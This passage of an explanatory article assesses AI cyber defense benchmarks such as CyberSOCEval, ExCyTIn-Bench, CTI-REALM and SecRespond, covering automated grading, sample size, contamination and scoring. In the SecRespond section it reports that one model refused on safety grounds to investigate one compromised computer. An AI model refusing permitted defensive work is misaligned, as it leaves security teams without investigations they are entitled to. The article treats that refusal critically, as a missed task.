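# Criteria for a Useful AI Cyber Defense Benchmark: Real-World Savings, Automated Grading and Sample Size

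## Defensive security work, benchmarks and the three criteria

An AI cyber defense benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring how well AI models protect computer systems, for example by reading security logs or working out what a malicious program does. The models are mostly large language models (LLMs), which take in and produce text. Buyers use benchmarks to compare models, and developers use them to find their models' weaknesses. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the technology company Meta and the security firm CrowdStrike, sets three criteria: high scores should go with real savings of effort, the evaluation should run without people, and the test should have enough questions to tell models apart. These criteria are individually reasonable but hard to meet together on one budget, because realistic work is hard to grade with software and long, realistic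 tasks are too expensive to write by the thousand.

### What defenders do

Many organizations have a security operations center (SOC), a team that monitors their systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the US not-for-profit research company MITRE, lists incident triage and analysis, threat intelligence and vulnerability management among a SOC's functions. SOC staff work from telemetry, the logs and event records that computers, networks and cloud services produce. Most organizations generate more telemetry than a SOC can process.

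Alerts alone can overwhelm a security team. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper, gives figures for a mid-sized organization that receives 4,500 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, they would take 750 hours to investigate, or nearly 94 analysts working eight-hour shifts without breaks. Teams therefore need triage, which means deciding which alerts to investigate and in what order.

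Most of what the logs record is harmless. The US standards agency's guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that breaks security policy or the law. Telling whether an adverse event is an incident often takes further analysis.

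In a hypothetical example of defensive security work, a monitoring program at a freight company raises an alert at 2:10 a.m. because the web server where customers upload shipping forms has started a command shell, a program for typing instructions directly to the machine. The night analyst has sixty other alerts waiting, but she takes this one first because web servers rarely have reason to open a shell and this server shares a network with the billing system.

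She checks the telemetry and finds that four minutes before the alert, an outside address sent the server a malformed form. The server then downloaded a program, and somebody used the server's account to log in to a billing computer. The company has an incident, so she disconnects both machines from the network. A malware analyst runs the downloaded program in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records every process the program starts and every address it contacts. The program collects saved passwords and sends them abroad, so the company must change the passwords as well as delete the program.

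A colleague checks the threat intelligence, the published and purchased knowledge about attackers. A three-week-old report describes a criminal group that breaks in through the same upload software, steals passwords and comes back within days to encrypt files for ransom. The report lists two addresses the group uses. The team searches ninety days of telemetry for them and finds a second infected server that had set off no alert. Searching without an alert to start from is called threat hunting. Developers repair the flaw in the upload software, and the night analyst writes a detection rule, which makes the monitoring program raise an alert whenever a web server opens a shell shortly after an upload.

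Real cases run longer. Recovery often takes weeks or months, according to Nelson and colleagues, who advise teams to share lessons as soon as they find them. Some steps have a clearer right answer than others, which matters for a benchmark. Software can check whether the program contacted a given address and can test a repair. But whether the shell alert should come before the other sixty depends on what the company stands to lose, and two good analysts might rank the alerts differently. In CyberSOCEval, Deason and colleagues cover malware analysis and threat intelligence. They left triage and incident response for later work, where they expect the subjectivity of "correct" priorities to be a key difficulty.

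### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark consists of items, each a single question or task. The harness is the software that gives the model prompts, tools and limits during the test. A grader decides whether each answer is right by checking it against the ground truth, the set of answers treated as correct. The score summarizes those decisions, often as the percentage of items answered correctly. An item from the freight company's case might consist of the sandbox record, a list of eight possible actions and an instruction to pick every action the program took. The ground truth would be the actions that a malware analyst had confirmed.

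Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares code, language models and people as graders. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it may reject a valid answer in a form its writer did not expect. A language model used as a grader, called an LLM judge, can handle free text, but its verdicts can vary between runs and need calibration against human ones. Human experts give the best judgments, but they are slow and expensive. The article also distinguishes what an AI agent reports from the result it achieved. For example, an agent might report that it has blocked an attacker's address, and the grader should check the firewall to confirm the block is there.

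A benchmark score measures the model and its harness together. In *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, Yan describes a test in which AI agents try to break into simulated company networks. Claude Sonnet 4 reached critical assets in 3 of 40 networks with one harness and in 37 of 40 with another. This test is offensive, but defensive agents also depend on their tools, so a buyer who sees a score with only the model's name could be badly misled.

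A single percentage of right answers leaves out too much when the task is to find things. Suppose the freight company's logs for one month contain 10 real attacks, and the new detection rule raises 20 alerts, 8 of them for real attacks. Recall, the share of real attacks that the rule finds, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The analyst could loosen the rule until it caught all 10 attacks, but if it then raised 100 alerts, precision would fall to 10%. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the time spent on false alarms would rise from two hours to fifteen.

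### The three criteria

The criteria, as Deason and colleagues give them, are short.

1. "High performance should translate to real-world efficiency gains." A model that scores well should save defenders effort in their actual work.
2. "Evaluation should be fully automated." Software should run the test and grade it.
3. The number of questions "should be sufficiently large to reliably detect moderate differences in model performance." A gap between two scores should reflect the models and not the luck of the questions.

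The first criterion, real-world savings, is the hardest to check, partly because SOCs keep poor records of their own efficiency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that "number of incidents handled" has been their most commonly reported measure for ten years running. This measures the volume of work but not its value, so a team could adopt a very good model and have no figures to show that it helped.

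The third criterion depends on the word "moderate", which Deason and colleagues don't quantify. It could mean two percentage points or ten. The choice largely determines how big the benchmark has to be, since small differences take many more questions to detect than large ones.

A benchmark meets the "fully automated" criterion if it runs and is graded without people, whether or not the AI system it tests can do security work without people. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, has a definition that fits this criterion: in an automated evaluation, no person directly judges whether the answer to each item is correct. People may still write the questions and settle the ground truth, as security experts did when they checked and edited CyberSOCEval's.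 Under the guidance, evaluators should also compare automated scores with human judgments on a sample.

Automated grading doesn't require an autonomous model, or vice versa. Software can grade a model that only answers an analyst's questions, and experts can grade an agent that investigated alone. The distinction matters because defenders may want help that isn't autonomous. In a 2024 laboratory study by Openime Oniagbi, which Deason and colleagues review, LLM assistance sped up the first round of triage considerably but worked best as a co-pilot to the analyst.

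### What a benchmark is for

How much each criterion matters depends on the decision. For a SOC manager choosing a model to deploy, real-world savings matter most, since a precise ranking is useless if a higher rank saves no work. Many managers face this choice. In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), with 444 respondents, 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

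Developers who use a benchmark to guide a model's training depend most on automated grading, because they may test more versions than any panel of experts could grade. A poor test also does the most damage here, because developers will train the model to do whatever earns a high score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that choosing to automate creates pressure to measure what machines can easily score instead of the ability evaluators care about.

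For someone tracking capability over time, such as a government institute, the number of questions matters most, because successive models may differ by only a few points. Anthropic's engineers find that 20 to 50 tasks are enough early in an agent's development, when each change has a large effect, but that mature agents may need larger tests. An automated benchmark is still not sufficient by itself. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice about draft guidance from the US standards agency, recommends such tests particularly where time, expertise or money is short, but says they cannot meet every objective.

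### What the short list leaves out

Three criteria are few by the standards of the field. *MEQA* (Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues, 2025), a framework for judging question-and-answer benchmarks, uses eight criteria, divided into 44 sub-criteria and scored from 1 to 5.

| MEQA criterion | What evaluators check | Nearest of the three criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization robustness | Whether models could have met the material in training | None |
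| Prompt robustness | Whether results hold when the wording changes | None |
| Evaluation design | Whether separate skills get separate scores, on a fine enough scale | None |
| Evaluator design | Whether human or AI judges have guidelines, expertise and consistency | Automation, which settles who grades but not how well |
| Reproducibility | Whether others can rerun the test | Automation, in part |
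| Comparability | Whether all models face the same setup | Automation, in part |
| Validity | Whether the tasks represent the real work | Efficiency gains |
| Reliability | Whether the statistics are sound, including repeated runs and error margins | Number of questions, in part |

CyberSOCEval's first criterion is stricter than MEQA's treatment of validity. A benchmark can do well on validity in MEQA if its tasks are realistic and its results agree with other measures of skill, whereas CyberSOCEval also requires an effect on defenders' daily work. The two lists are also in tension over grading. CyberSOCEval calls for automated grading, and the simplest kind to automate marks answers only as right or wrong, but evaluators using MEQA give a benchmark a lower score for grading that way.

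Raldua Veuthey and colleagues applied their framework to nine security benchmarks, all older than CyberSOCEval, and average scores ranged from 2.7 to 3.6. Most benchmarks scored well on reproducibility and comparability but badly on prompt robustness and reliability. The ranking deserves little weight because there were only three human raters and one AI rater. The weaknesses are more informative, since the human raters gave identical scores on over 80% of the sub-criteria and never differed by more than a point.

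The most serious omission from the short list is contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on a benchmark's questions or answers and so scores higher than it would on unseen ones. A benchmark could meet the second and third criteria and still measure memorization. Keeping the questions private reduces the risk, but CyberSOCEval is open source so that anyone can use and extend it. Using recent material also helps. A test on attacking smart contracts (programs that hold and move digital money), which Yan also describes, includes a separate group of contracts that attackers exploited only after the models' training data ended.

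The three criteria also omit saturation. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them, and adding questions of the same difficulty will not help much. This can happen quickly. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year.

### Four ways to build one

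There are four main views of how to build a defensive benchmark. The first is that it should be a large exam with fixed answers that a program can mark, as in CyberSOCEval. The second is that it should give an AI agent a whole investigation, from the alert through the logs to a conclusion. The third is that the score should show what matters to a SOC manager: the share of attacks found, the false alarms and the cost. The fourth is that it should time analysts working with and without AI.

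Supporters of defensive security benchmarks disagree about whether a higher score saves defenders any time, whether a program can grade defensive work correctly, and how many items it takes to tell two models apart.

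## The case for a large exam graded by machine

In CyberSOCEval, a model reads a document about an attack and answers multiple-choice questions about it. Deason and colleagues wanted an open test because defenders had few they could run themselves. The security firm Sophos had tested language models on three SOC tasks in 2024, including turning an analyst's question into a search of the telemetry, but it did not release the tests. With an open exam, a developer and a buyer can separately give a new model the same questions and compare results.

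An exam can be useful even if its scores don't match performance at work, because a SOC manager choosing between two models mainly needs to know which one reasons better about security evidence. A trial in the manager's own SOC would be more realistic, but other SOCs could not repeat it, and the developers might replace both models before it ended. Deason and colleagues claim only that their exam gives "a relative signal" about the reasoning of any two systems. They also want it to give developers a "hill to climb", with scores low enough to leave room for improvement.

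The exam is also quick to run. In *CT0*, a paper from the security company Alias Robotics, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) gave 478 of the malware questions to several models. The largest, with 800 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), took about four seconds per question. At that rate, it would finish all 478 in 33 minutes, even one at a time. Models that reason at length before answering would take longer. Writing the questions takes more work because experts have to check each one, but the benchmark's developers only have to do it once.

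### Making the questions

For the malware questions, the team started with malicious programs that were public, common and aimed at businesses running Windows. They ran each one in CrowdStrike's sandbox, on a 32-bit copy of Windows 7, and the sandbox produced a report of the processes the program started, the files it extracted and the known malicious patterns it matched. The samples fall into five groups:

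- programs that disable security software
- ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment
- Remcos, a family of programs that give an attacker remote control of a computer
- infostealers, which collect passwords and other sensitive data
- "unhooking" programs, which tamper with the hooks that security software uses to monitor other programs.

Llama 3.2 90B, a language model from Meta, then drafted the questions. It was instructed to act as a SOC expert with more than 15 years of experience and write hard interview questions about each report, with around six options and possibly several correct ones. The questions covered eight topics. A validator model checked each draft and discarded invalid ones, and the software repeated the process until it produced a valid question or reached the attempt limit. Finally, security experts checked every question and edited it where necessary. This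 produced 609 questions.

The threat intelligence questions draw on 45 reports from CrowdStrike and three US government sources: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The model under test receives each report as images, one per page.

The team used two methods to draft these questions. In the first, a Llama model wrote questions for a list of security categories, such as the stages of an attack, and a validator was instructed to reject any question whose answer appeared directly in the report. In the second, a Llama model reduced the report to chains of relationships, such as one linking a criminal group to the program it uses, the flaw that program exploits and the industry that depends on the flawed product. The model then wrote questions that required following at least three links and knowing enough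 about security to interpret them. People wrote a few more questions that depend entirely on a chart or picture, bringing the total to 588.

Some of the drafting instructions are hard to reconcile with a fixed answer key. The instructions for the relationship questions call for "nuanced decisions about priorities", the same kind of judgment that makes triage hard to grade. The expert reviewers therefore had to catch any question with more than one defensible answer.

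### Scoring and guessing

The main score is exact-match accuracy, the share of items on which a model picks every correct option and no wrong one. If an item about the freight company's malicious program has eight options and A, C and F are correct, a model that picks only A and C gets no credit, the same as a model that picks only B.

Deason and colleagues also report a score with partial credit, the Jaccard score. This is the number of options that appear in both the model's answer and the key, divided by the number that appear in either:

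Jaccard score = |answer ∩ key| / |answer ∪ key|

The model that picked A and C scores 2/3. A model that picked A, C, F and one wrong option scores 3/4, and a model that picked all eight scores 3/8. A model's Jaccard score is its average over all items.

The two scores can give very different impressions. In Mayoral-Vilches's test, the 800-billion-parameter model had an exact-match accuracy of 30.3% and a Jaccard score of 0.573. The exactly right answers account for 0.303 of the Jaccard score, so the other answers must have averaged about 0.39, which means many of them were partly right. Whether partly right answers deserve credit depends on the job. If an analyst cleans up after only two of a program's three actions, the third remains in place, which is a reason to use exact match. A SOC also needs to know whether a model tends to miss real actions or report false ones, and neither score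 shows this.

Exact match makes guessing nearly worthless. Deason and colleagues calculate what a random guesser would score. For the threat intelligence exam, they assume that every question has six options and that the guesser picks at random how many to choose, then picks that many at random. If two options are correct, the guesser has a 1/6 chance of deciding to choose two and then a 1/15 chance of choosing the right pair, because there are 15 possible pairs. The overall chance is 1/90. The other rows of this table are calculated the same way.

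| Correct options | Questions | Chance of an exact guess | Contribution to the score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 1/36 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 256 | 1/90 | 0.484 |
| 3 | 113 | 1/120 | 0.160 |
| 4 | 12 | 1/90 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/36 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 4 | 1/6 | 0.113 |
| Total | 588 | | 1.739 |

Each contribution is the row's share of the 588 questions multiplied by the chance of an exact guess, and the total is about 1.7%. Deason and colleagues put the top of the range at 2.9%, for a guesser who always chooses two options. That is too low, because a guesser who always chooses one option would get 201/588 × 1/6, or 5.7%. They do consider the one-option guesser on the malware exam, who gets 4.3%, compared with 0.63% for a guesser who varies the number of options. The error hardly matters because every model they tested on threat intelligence scored above 40%.

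A more demanding baseline would be the score of a model that knows about security but never sees the report. Deason and colleagues give a shortened, made-up example of a malware item, in which one question asks which Windows function call most suggests process injection (running code inside another program). A model with general security knowledge could answer that without the report. If many of the real questions are like this, the exam partly measures general knowledge, and comparing scores with random guessing would not reveal that.

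Deason and colleagues also give no score for human analysts, so it is unclear whether 34% is poor or close to what an expert would get under the same strict marking.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 models, which came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, scored 23% to 34% on malware analysis and 43% to 53% on threat intelligence. The malware range is from the overview in the revised paper, which Deason and colleagues corrected after a Microsoft team reported a bug in the benchmark's code. One passage in the revised paper still gives 15% to 28% for malware analysis, apparently left over from before the correction.

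Larger and newer models generally did better, as they should on a test of ability. Models also scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher on threat intelligence when they received the text of a report instead of images of its pages. Giving them both was no better than text alone, and sometimes slightly worse. On one question that depended on a screenshot, all six models answered correctly from the images, but only three did when they also had the text. A SOC that feeds reports to a model could use these results directly, and they would have been hard to get without an automated test that can run the same questions with different forms of input.

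Deason and colleagues also reran the exam with sandbox reports cut down to the fields they considered essential. The full reports often came close to 128,000 tokens (pieces of words), the most that several of the models could read at once. Most models scored a couple of percentage points lower on the shorter reports, but no difference was statistically significant.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, surprisingly had no large advantage, although they had done dramatically better in mathematics and programming. Deason and colleagues suggest that developers had not trained these models to reason about security. If some answers in the key are debatable, the exam could also be responsible, because better reasoning will not help with those questions.

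Mayoral-Vilches's results from October 2026 give some idea of how newer models do on the malware questions. He tested an open Qwen model and three models from his own company.

| Model | Parameters | Exact-match accuracy on 478 malware questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 20.1% |
| alias3-micro | 4 billion | 21.1% |
| alias3-mini | 30 billion | 28.2% |
| alias3-max | 800 billion | 30.3% |

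The exam separates the small models from the larger ones but barely separates the two largest, which answered 135 and 145 questions correctly. They were much further apart, at 40.9% and 56.1%, on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that Mayoral-Vilches ran as 171 subtasks. The malware questions may therefore be a weak test of whatever distinguishes these models. But he ran the smaller models with reasoning switched off and the largest with it set low. When he let alias3-micro reason for a limited time before answering, its score rose from 20.7% to 25.7%. That is a larger benefit than the 2025 results would suggest, though for only one small model.

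None of this shows how the leading models of 2026 would do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published CyberSOCEval scores for their current models, so it is unclear whether the exam can still tell them apart. Deason and colleagues concluded in 2025 that models were far from saturating it, but that conclusion is now too old to rely on because they finished their research before Claude 4 and GPT-5 came out.

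### What exam questions measure

CyberSOCEval is an open-book exam because the model can read the report while answering. Two other benchmarks show the effect of asking questions that depend more on what a model already knows.

CTIBench, a 2024 benchmark of threat intelligence, includes multiple-choice questions about attackers, their methods and the defenses against them. It also has tasks without answer options, such as root-cause mapping, in which a model reads the public record of a software vulnerability and names the type of weakness behind it from a standard catalog. A program can grade this by comparing the model's answer with the correct label, so automated grading doesn't require multiple choice. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists 1,000 items for root-cause mapping but only 60 for picking out attack techniques from a description, so one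 answer moves the score on that task by 1.7 percentage points.

Specialized training can greatly raise scores on such tasks. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on security material, that scored 86% on root-cause mapping. A general-purpose model of the same size and family scored 63%. A 14-billion-parameter version also scored 86%, compared with 72% for DeepSeek V3, a model nearly fifty times its size. On CTIBench's multiple-choice questions, the scores of the 14-billion-parameter model and DeepSeek V3 differed by only about two percentage points.

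Developers could fairly take this as proof that an exam works as a target. Buyers should be more careful, because a model that is excellent at assigning catalog labels may be ordinary at everything else. Contamination is also a risk. The same paper excludes one competing model from its CTIBench comparison because that model's developers built its training set from CTIBench.

Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) built *CyberCertBench* from questions on websites where people share practice material for professional certificates. They removed duplicates, checked the answers by hand and scored by exact match. The questions test knowledge without supplying a document. Unlike CyberSOCEval, the benchmark has a human standard for comparison, since the pass mark for such certificates is typically about 80%.

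The best models of 2025 met or passed that mark on questions from Cisco, which makes networking equipment, and came close to perfect scores on two older tests of general security knowledge. On questions about configuring products from the security company Fortinet, the best score was 62.4%. An average over all the questions would hide this difference, which matters to anyone who manages Fortinet equipment. The difference also suggests that an exam is most informative when its subject is specific. Even so, knowing the correct settings does not show that a model can spot a misconfiguration on a live network.

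Keppler and colleagues also tried a simple remedy for saturation. They gave the questions to three small models and removed any that at least two of them answered correctly, which eliminated about half the questions. A small exam would have too few questions left after such a cut, which is a good practical reason to write many at the start. Even with a large exam, though, the harder version has fewer questions and so is less able to detect small differences between the leading models.

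### How far the exam meets its own criteria

CyberSOCEval comes closer to meeting the second criterion, automated grading, than the other two. Deason and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to make results as repeatable and easy to interpret as possible. They still had to adjust the instructions by hand for a model when the program could not read a large share of its answers. Mayoral-Vilches had a similar problem when he limited the length of answers, and 29 of the largest model's 478 answers were invalid. When he allowed longer answers, all 478 were valid, but the model's score rose only from 29.7% to 30.3%.

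The third criterion is sample size, and the exam has 1,197 questions across its two parts. Deason and colleagues publish 95% confidence intervals with the scores, but not the smallest score difference the exam can reliably detect.

The evidence is weakest for the first criterion, real-world savings. Deason and colleagues rely on the experience of the security experts on their team, who picked malware analysis and threat intelligence as essential tasks that take up much skilled labor. It is plausible that a model that is good at questions about a time-consuming job should save analysts time. The choice of tasks shows only where a model could save time, though, and nobody timed analysts to see whether it does. A model that answers a third of the questions exactly right might speed up the work, or slow it down by giving analysts more answers to check.

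Deason and colleagues acknowledge that using Llama models to write the questions could favor Llama models taking the exam. They used Llama to comply with other companies' terms of use, and they tried to reduce the bias by drafting in several stages and having people edit the questions extensively. They do not measure how much bias is left, so a buyer should be cautious about a narrow lead for a Llama model.

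The malware exam covers only Windows and only attacks that begin when someone runs a malicious file. Deason and colleagues argue that its results also give some indication of performance on other attacks, because most system events leave the same traces in the logs whether a program or a person typing commands caused them. This is reasonable, but they have not tested it. They also acknowledge that the exam may miss other important threats, such as the theft of confidential designs.

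Deason and colleagues also warn that scores do not predict performance in production. A SOC's logs and the attacks it faces may be very different from those in the exam, and the researchers expect many organizations to want private tests built from their own data. But the "relative signal" holds only if the model that does better on the exam also does better on the SOC's own logs. Data different enough to change the scores could also change the ranking. Deason and colleagues do not compare rankings on the exam with rankings inside any SOC, and doing so for even a few organizations would greatly strengthen their case.

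Last, they concede that real work may call for free-form answers and for deciding when to act. Multiple choice leaves out much of this, because the options list what to consider and the report contains the evidence the model needs. In the freight company's case, the team found the second infected server because someone thought to search ninety days of telemetry for two addresses. An exam could offer that search as option D, but it would then not test whether the model would have thought of it unprompted.

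## The case for testing whole investigations

*LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, by the security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, reviews four benchmarks and argues that the hardest parts of the work in a security operations center (SOC) are choosing the right question and finding the evidence, and that an exam does both for the model. SentinelLABS also objects that the model isn't penalized for wrong answers and can never reply that it needs to check another log first.

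The exams also don't measure the outcomes that matter to a security team, such as how long it takes to detect an attack, contain it and repair the damage. In the freight company's case, an exam that tests whether a model recognizes a password stealer from a sandbox report could not show whether the team would have disconnected the billing computer an hour sooner with the model's help.

Deason and colleagues concede much of this, but they chose multiple choice because its results are repeatable and easy to interpret. The results of an investigation are less repeatable and harder to interpret, because an agent may take a different route each time and can go wrong at any of thirty steps. SentinelLABS accepts that exams are easy to grade at scale and allow clean statistical comparisons.

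The disagreement depends largely on whether the models that do best on exam questions also do best on whole investigations. If they do, the exam is a substitute that takes less work to run. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models that scored 70% on knowledge tests scored only 20% to 40% on multi-step attack scenarios. This shows that the scenarios are harder, but not that the exam ranks models wrongly, since all the models' scores could have dropped by a similar amount.

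Most participants in this debate, including SentinelOne, Microsoft and the startup Simbian, sell security products. CrowdStrike, which built the exam with Meta, also sells them, as does the Chinese technology company Alibaba through its cloud business. The group that designed SOC-bench is from Pennsylvania State University.

### ExCyTIn-Bench

To build *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), most of them from Microsoft, set up the computer systems of a fictional ski company on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They then simulated eight attacks modeled on real ones, including a ransomware campaign and a takeover of business email accounts. The attacks lasted from 11 minutes to more than five days and left traces in 57 tables of logs. An agent receives a question about one attack and searches the tables with SQL, a standard language for querying databases. It isn't told how the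 tables are organized and can take at most 25 steps.

Wu and colleagues built a graph of each attack that links every alert to the accounts, machines, files and addresses it involves. To create a question, their software picks two alerts. The first alert and two items linked to it become the background, and an item linked to the second alert becomes the answer. A language model then writes the question. The shortest path between the two alerts gives a reference solution. The method produced 7,542 questions, of which 589 form the test.

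Agents earn full credit for a right answer even if they don't follow the reference path. In one question, the agent had to find an account's security identifier. The reference solution was to find the user's ID and use it to look up the identifier. An agent running GPT-4o took a longer route through two email logs and still found the right answer.

A wrong answer can earn partial credit if it contains facts from the reference path. The last fact before the answer is worth 0.4, the one before it 0.4² = 0.16, the one before that 0.4³ = 0.064, and so on. An agent that reported all three but got the final answer wrong would score 0.624, and no wrong answer can reach 0.67. The average reward may therefore be higher than the share of questions answered correctly.

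Scores rose quickly. The best score in the version of the paper that SentinelLABS reviewed was 0.368, which SentinelLABS took as a sign that models struggle with multi-step investigations. Microsoft reported 56.2% for GPT-5 in October 2025, and the current version of the paper lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.606.

SentinelLABS considers ExCyTIn-Bench the closest of the four to real work, but also calls it "a Microsoft snow globe" with one fictional company, well-studied attacks and tidy tables. The agent still starts from a good question. A GPT-4o experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests how much prepared evidence helps.

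| Logs the agent could search | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Alerts only | 0.459 |
| Alerts and raw logs | 0.260 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 |

The effect arises partly because the questions come from the alert tables. When the agent had to search all 44 days of logs instead of only the logs for one attack, its reward fell only from 0.260 to 0.248. Wu and colleagues explain that the questions tend to mention when events happened, which helps the agent considerably.

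Scores on the benchmark also depend heavily on database skills. Across models, the reward had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of queries that ran successfully. A SOC whose software writes the queries would have less use for this ranking.

Microsoft argues that ExCyTIn-Bench improves on multiple-choice tests because their answers can be guessed. This is a weak argument against CyberSOCEval, where random guessing would score about 2% on the threat intelligence questions. The stronger argument is that ExCyTIn-Bench requires the agent to find the evidence. Microsoft uses the benchmark to improve its own security products, so it has an interest in the benchmark's reputation.

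### CTI-REALM

CTI-REALM, also from Microsoft, tests the last task the freight company's night analyst did, writing a detection rule. Chakraborty and colleagues carried out attacks on real machines in an isolated part of Azure and recorded the telemetry. An agent receives a description of what to detect and can search 37 published threat reports, a catalog of attack techniques, a collection of existing rules, and logs from 12 sources. The logs contain harmless activity as well as the attack.

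The agent must write its rule both as a Sigma rule, a common format that many security products can use, and as a working query in KQL, Microsoft's language for searching logs. Of the full test's 50 tasks, 25 are on Linux computers, 17 on Kubernetes (software that runs applications across many machines) and 8 on Azure's cloud services.

One Linux task is to write a rule that detects commands "piped" to `at`. The `at` program runs a command at a later time, and a pipe passes text from one program to another, so an attacker can use the two together to schedule a malicious program. Chakraborty and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 handled the task in 11 steps.

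The agent first listed the available reports and tables and identified the technique as "scheduled task". The first reports it opened were about a Linux scheduler other than `at`. It searched again and found a report about `at` from the security company Elastic, then an existing Sigma rule for `at`. Its first query returned some uses of the program, and a narrower one found commands of the form `echo 'command' | at now + 3 minutes`. After several more queries, it identified three variants: commands piped to `at`, commands read from a file, and commands wrapped in another program. It wrote a query for all three, which returned ten results, then checked the format of its answer and submitted it.

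| What earns credit | How it is graded | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a relevant threat report and explaining the choice | LLM judge | 12.5 | 11.2 |
| Naming the right attack techniques | Overlap with the key | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Looking in the right log tables | Overlap with the key | 10 | 10 |
| Running at least two successful queries | Yes or no | 5 | 5 |
| Quality of the rule | F1 score for the query, LLM judge for the Sigma rule | 65 | 26.5 |
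| Total | | 100 | 60.2 |

Chakraborty and colleagues give the total as 55.2, but the parts add up to 60.2. The difference equals the credit for running queries, so they may have left that credit out of the sum.

The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The agent's query scored 0.35. A query that found every relevant log entry would get that score if only about a fifth of the entries it returned were correct. The score was probably low because the agent's query returned any use of `at`, while the answer key also required a pipe. But a defender might also want to see commands that `at` reads from a file, since an attacker can use those too. The agent may therefore have lost points for a rule that was broader than the task but no worse for a SOC.

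The agent earned nearly all the points for its working method but well under half of the points for its rule. A SOC would deploy only the rule, so a total score of 55 or 60 overstates how useful the agent's work would be.

Credit for method can also mislead researchers. When Chakraborty and colleagues took away the agents' access to threat reports, Claude Opus 4.5's score dropped from 0.612 to 0.462. They conclude that the reports are essential for good rules. But an agent without reports automatically loses the credit for finding one, which accounts for about 0.11 of the 0.15 drop. The score for rule quality fell by only 0.06, which lowered the total by 0.04.

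In the first published results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.637 (95% confidence interval 0.562 to 0.712), and the best OpenAI model scored 0.572. The average over all models was 0.585 on Linux but only 0.282 on the cloud tasks, which require connecting evidence from several sources. Chakraborty and colleagues also report that GPT-5 models did better with medium reasoning than with high reasoning, and suggest that the models were overthinking. The evidence for this is weak, because the differences were one to two points, smaller than the standard error of any of the scores. Microsoft found that GPT-5 did considerably worse on ExCyTIn-Bench with less reasoning.

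Later scores are higher. Microsoft's post *CTI-REALM*, updated after a test of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, gives the top three Claude models scores of 0.624 to 0.685. The highest is presumably Mythos Preview's. In July 2026, Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reported 72.1% for the company's own commercial product, which coordinates several AI agents.

### SecRespond

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, starts after the attacker has succeeded. The agent receives a copy of a hacked computer's disk, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. It must report how the attacker got in, which weaknesses and risky settings the computer has, and how to clean it up.

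The researchers attacked each of ten computers over a real network, choosing attacks that resembled those on 372 cloud computers that had actually been compromised. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions set off alerts, and the rest just left changes on the disk. An agent that only follows the alerts will therefore miss most of the attack, which largely answers SentinelLABS's complaint about prepared evidence.

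Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints, each about one thing the agent should find or fix. A checkpoint is worth up to three points for detection, one each for finding the problem, giving supporting evidence and identifying the correct cause. It is worth up to two more for planning, one for a correct repair and one for a complete repair. Three LLM judges score the reports, and on a sample their scores were close to a human expert's.

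All 23 models scored higher on detection than on planning. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% on detection and 36.0% on planning. A typical plan stopped the malicious program but did not replace the stolen passwords or check that the company's own services still worked. At the freight company, a plan like that would have let the attackers log back in. No model found and repaired everything on any computer.

Models did much better than a conventional scanner that Wang and colleagues ran on the same disks. The scanner scored 2.1% on finding persistence mechanisms, the changes attackers make to keep access after a restart. Even the weakest model scored 38.4%.

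Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest overall scores, 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, but it refused on safety grounds to investigate one of the ten computers. Wang and colleagues averaged its scores over the other nine. If the refusal counted as zero, its scores would drop to 71.1% and 59.1%, and its rank by the average of the two would fall from first to seventh. A SOC manager should probably count the refusal as zero, because the team would still have to investigate that computer.

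The agent's instructions also affect the result. Wang and colleagues gave some models a written procedure based on how Alibaba's incident responders work, with no details of the test cases. On a computer that attackers had entered by guessing the password, GPT-5.4's planning score rose from 26% to 83%. A low score without the procedure may reflect a lack of instructions more than a lack of ability. But with the procedure, GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one computer, possibly because the model stopped after completing its steps.

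### Cyber Defense Benchmark

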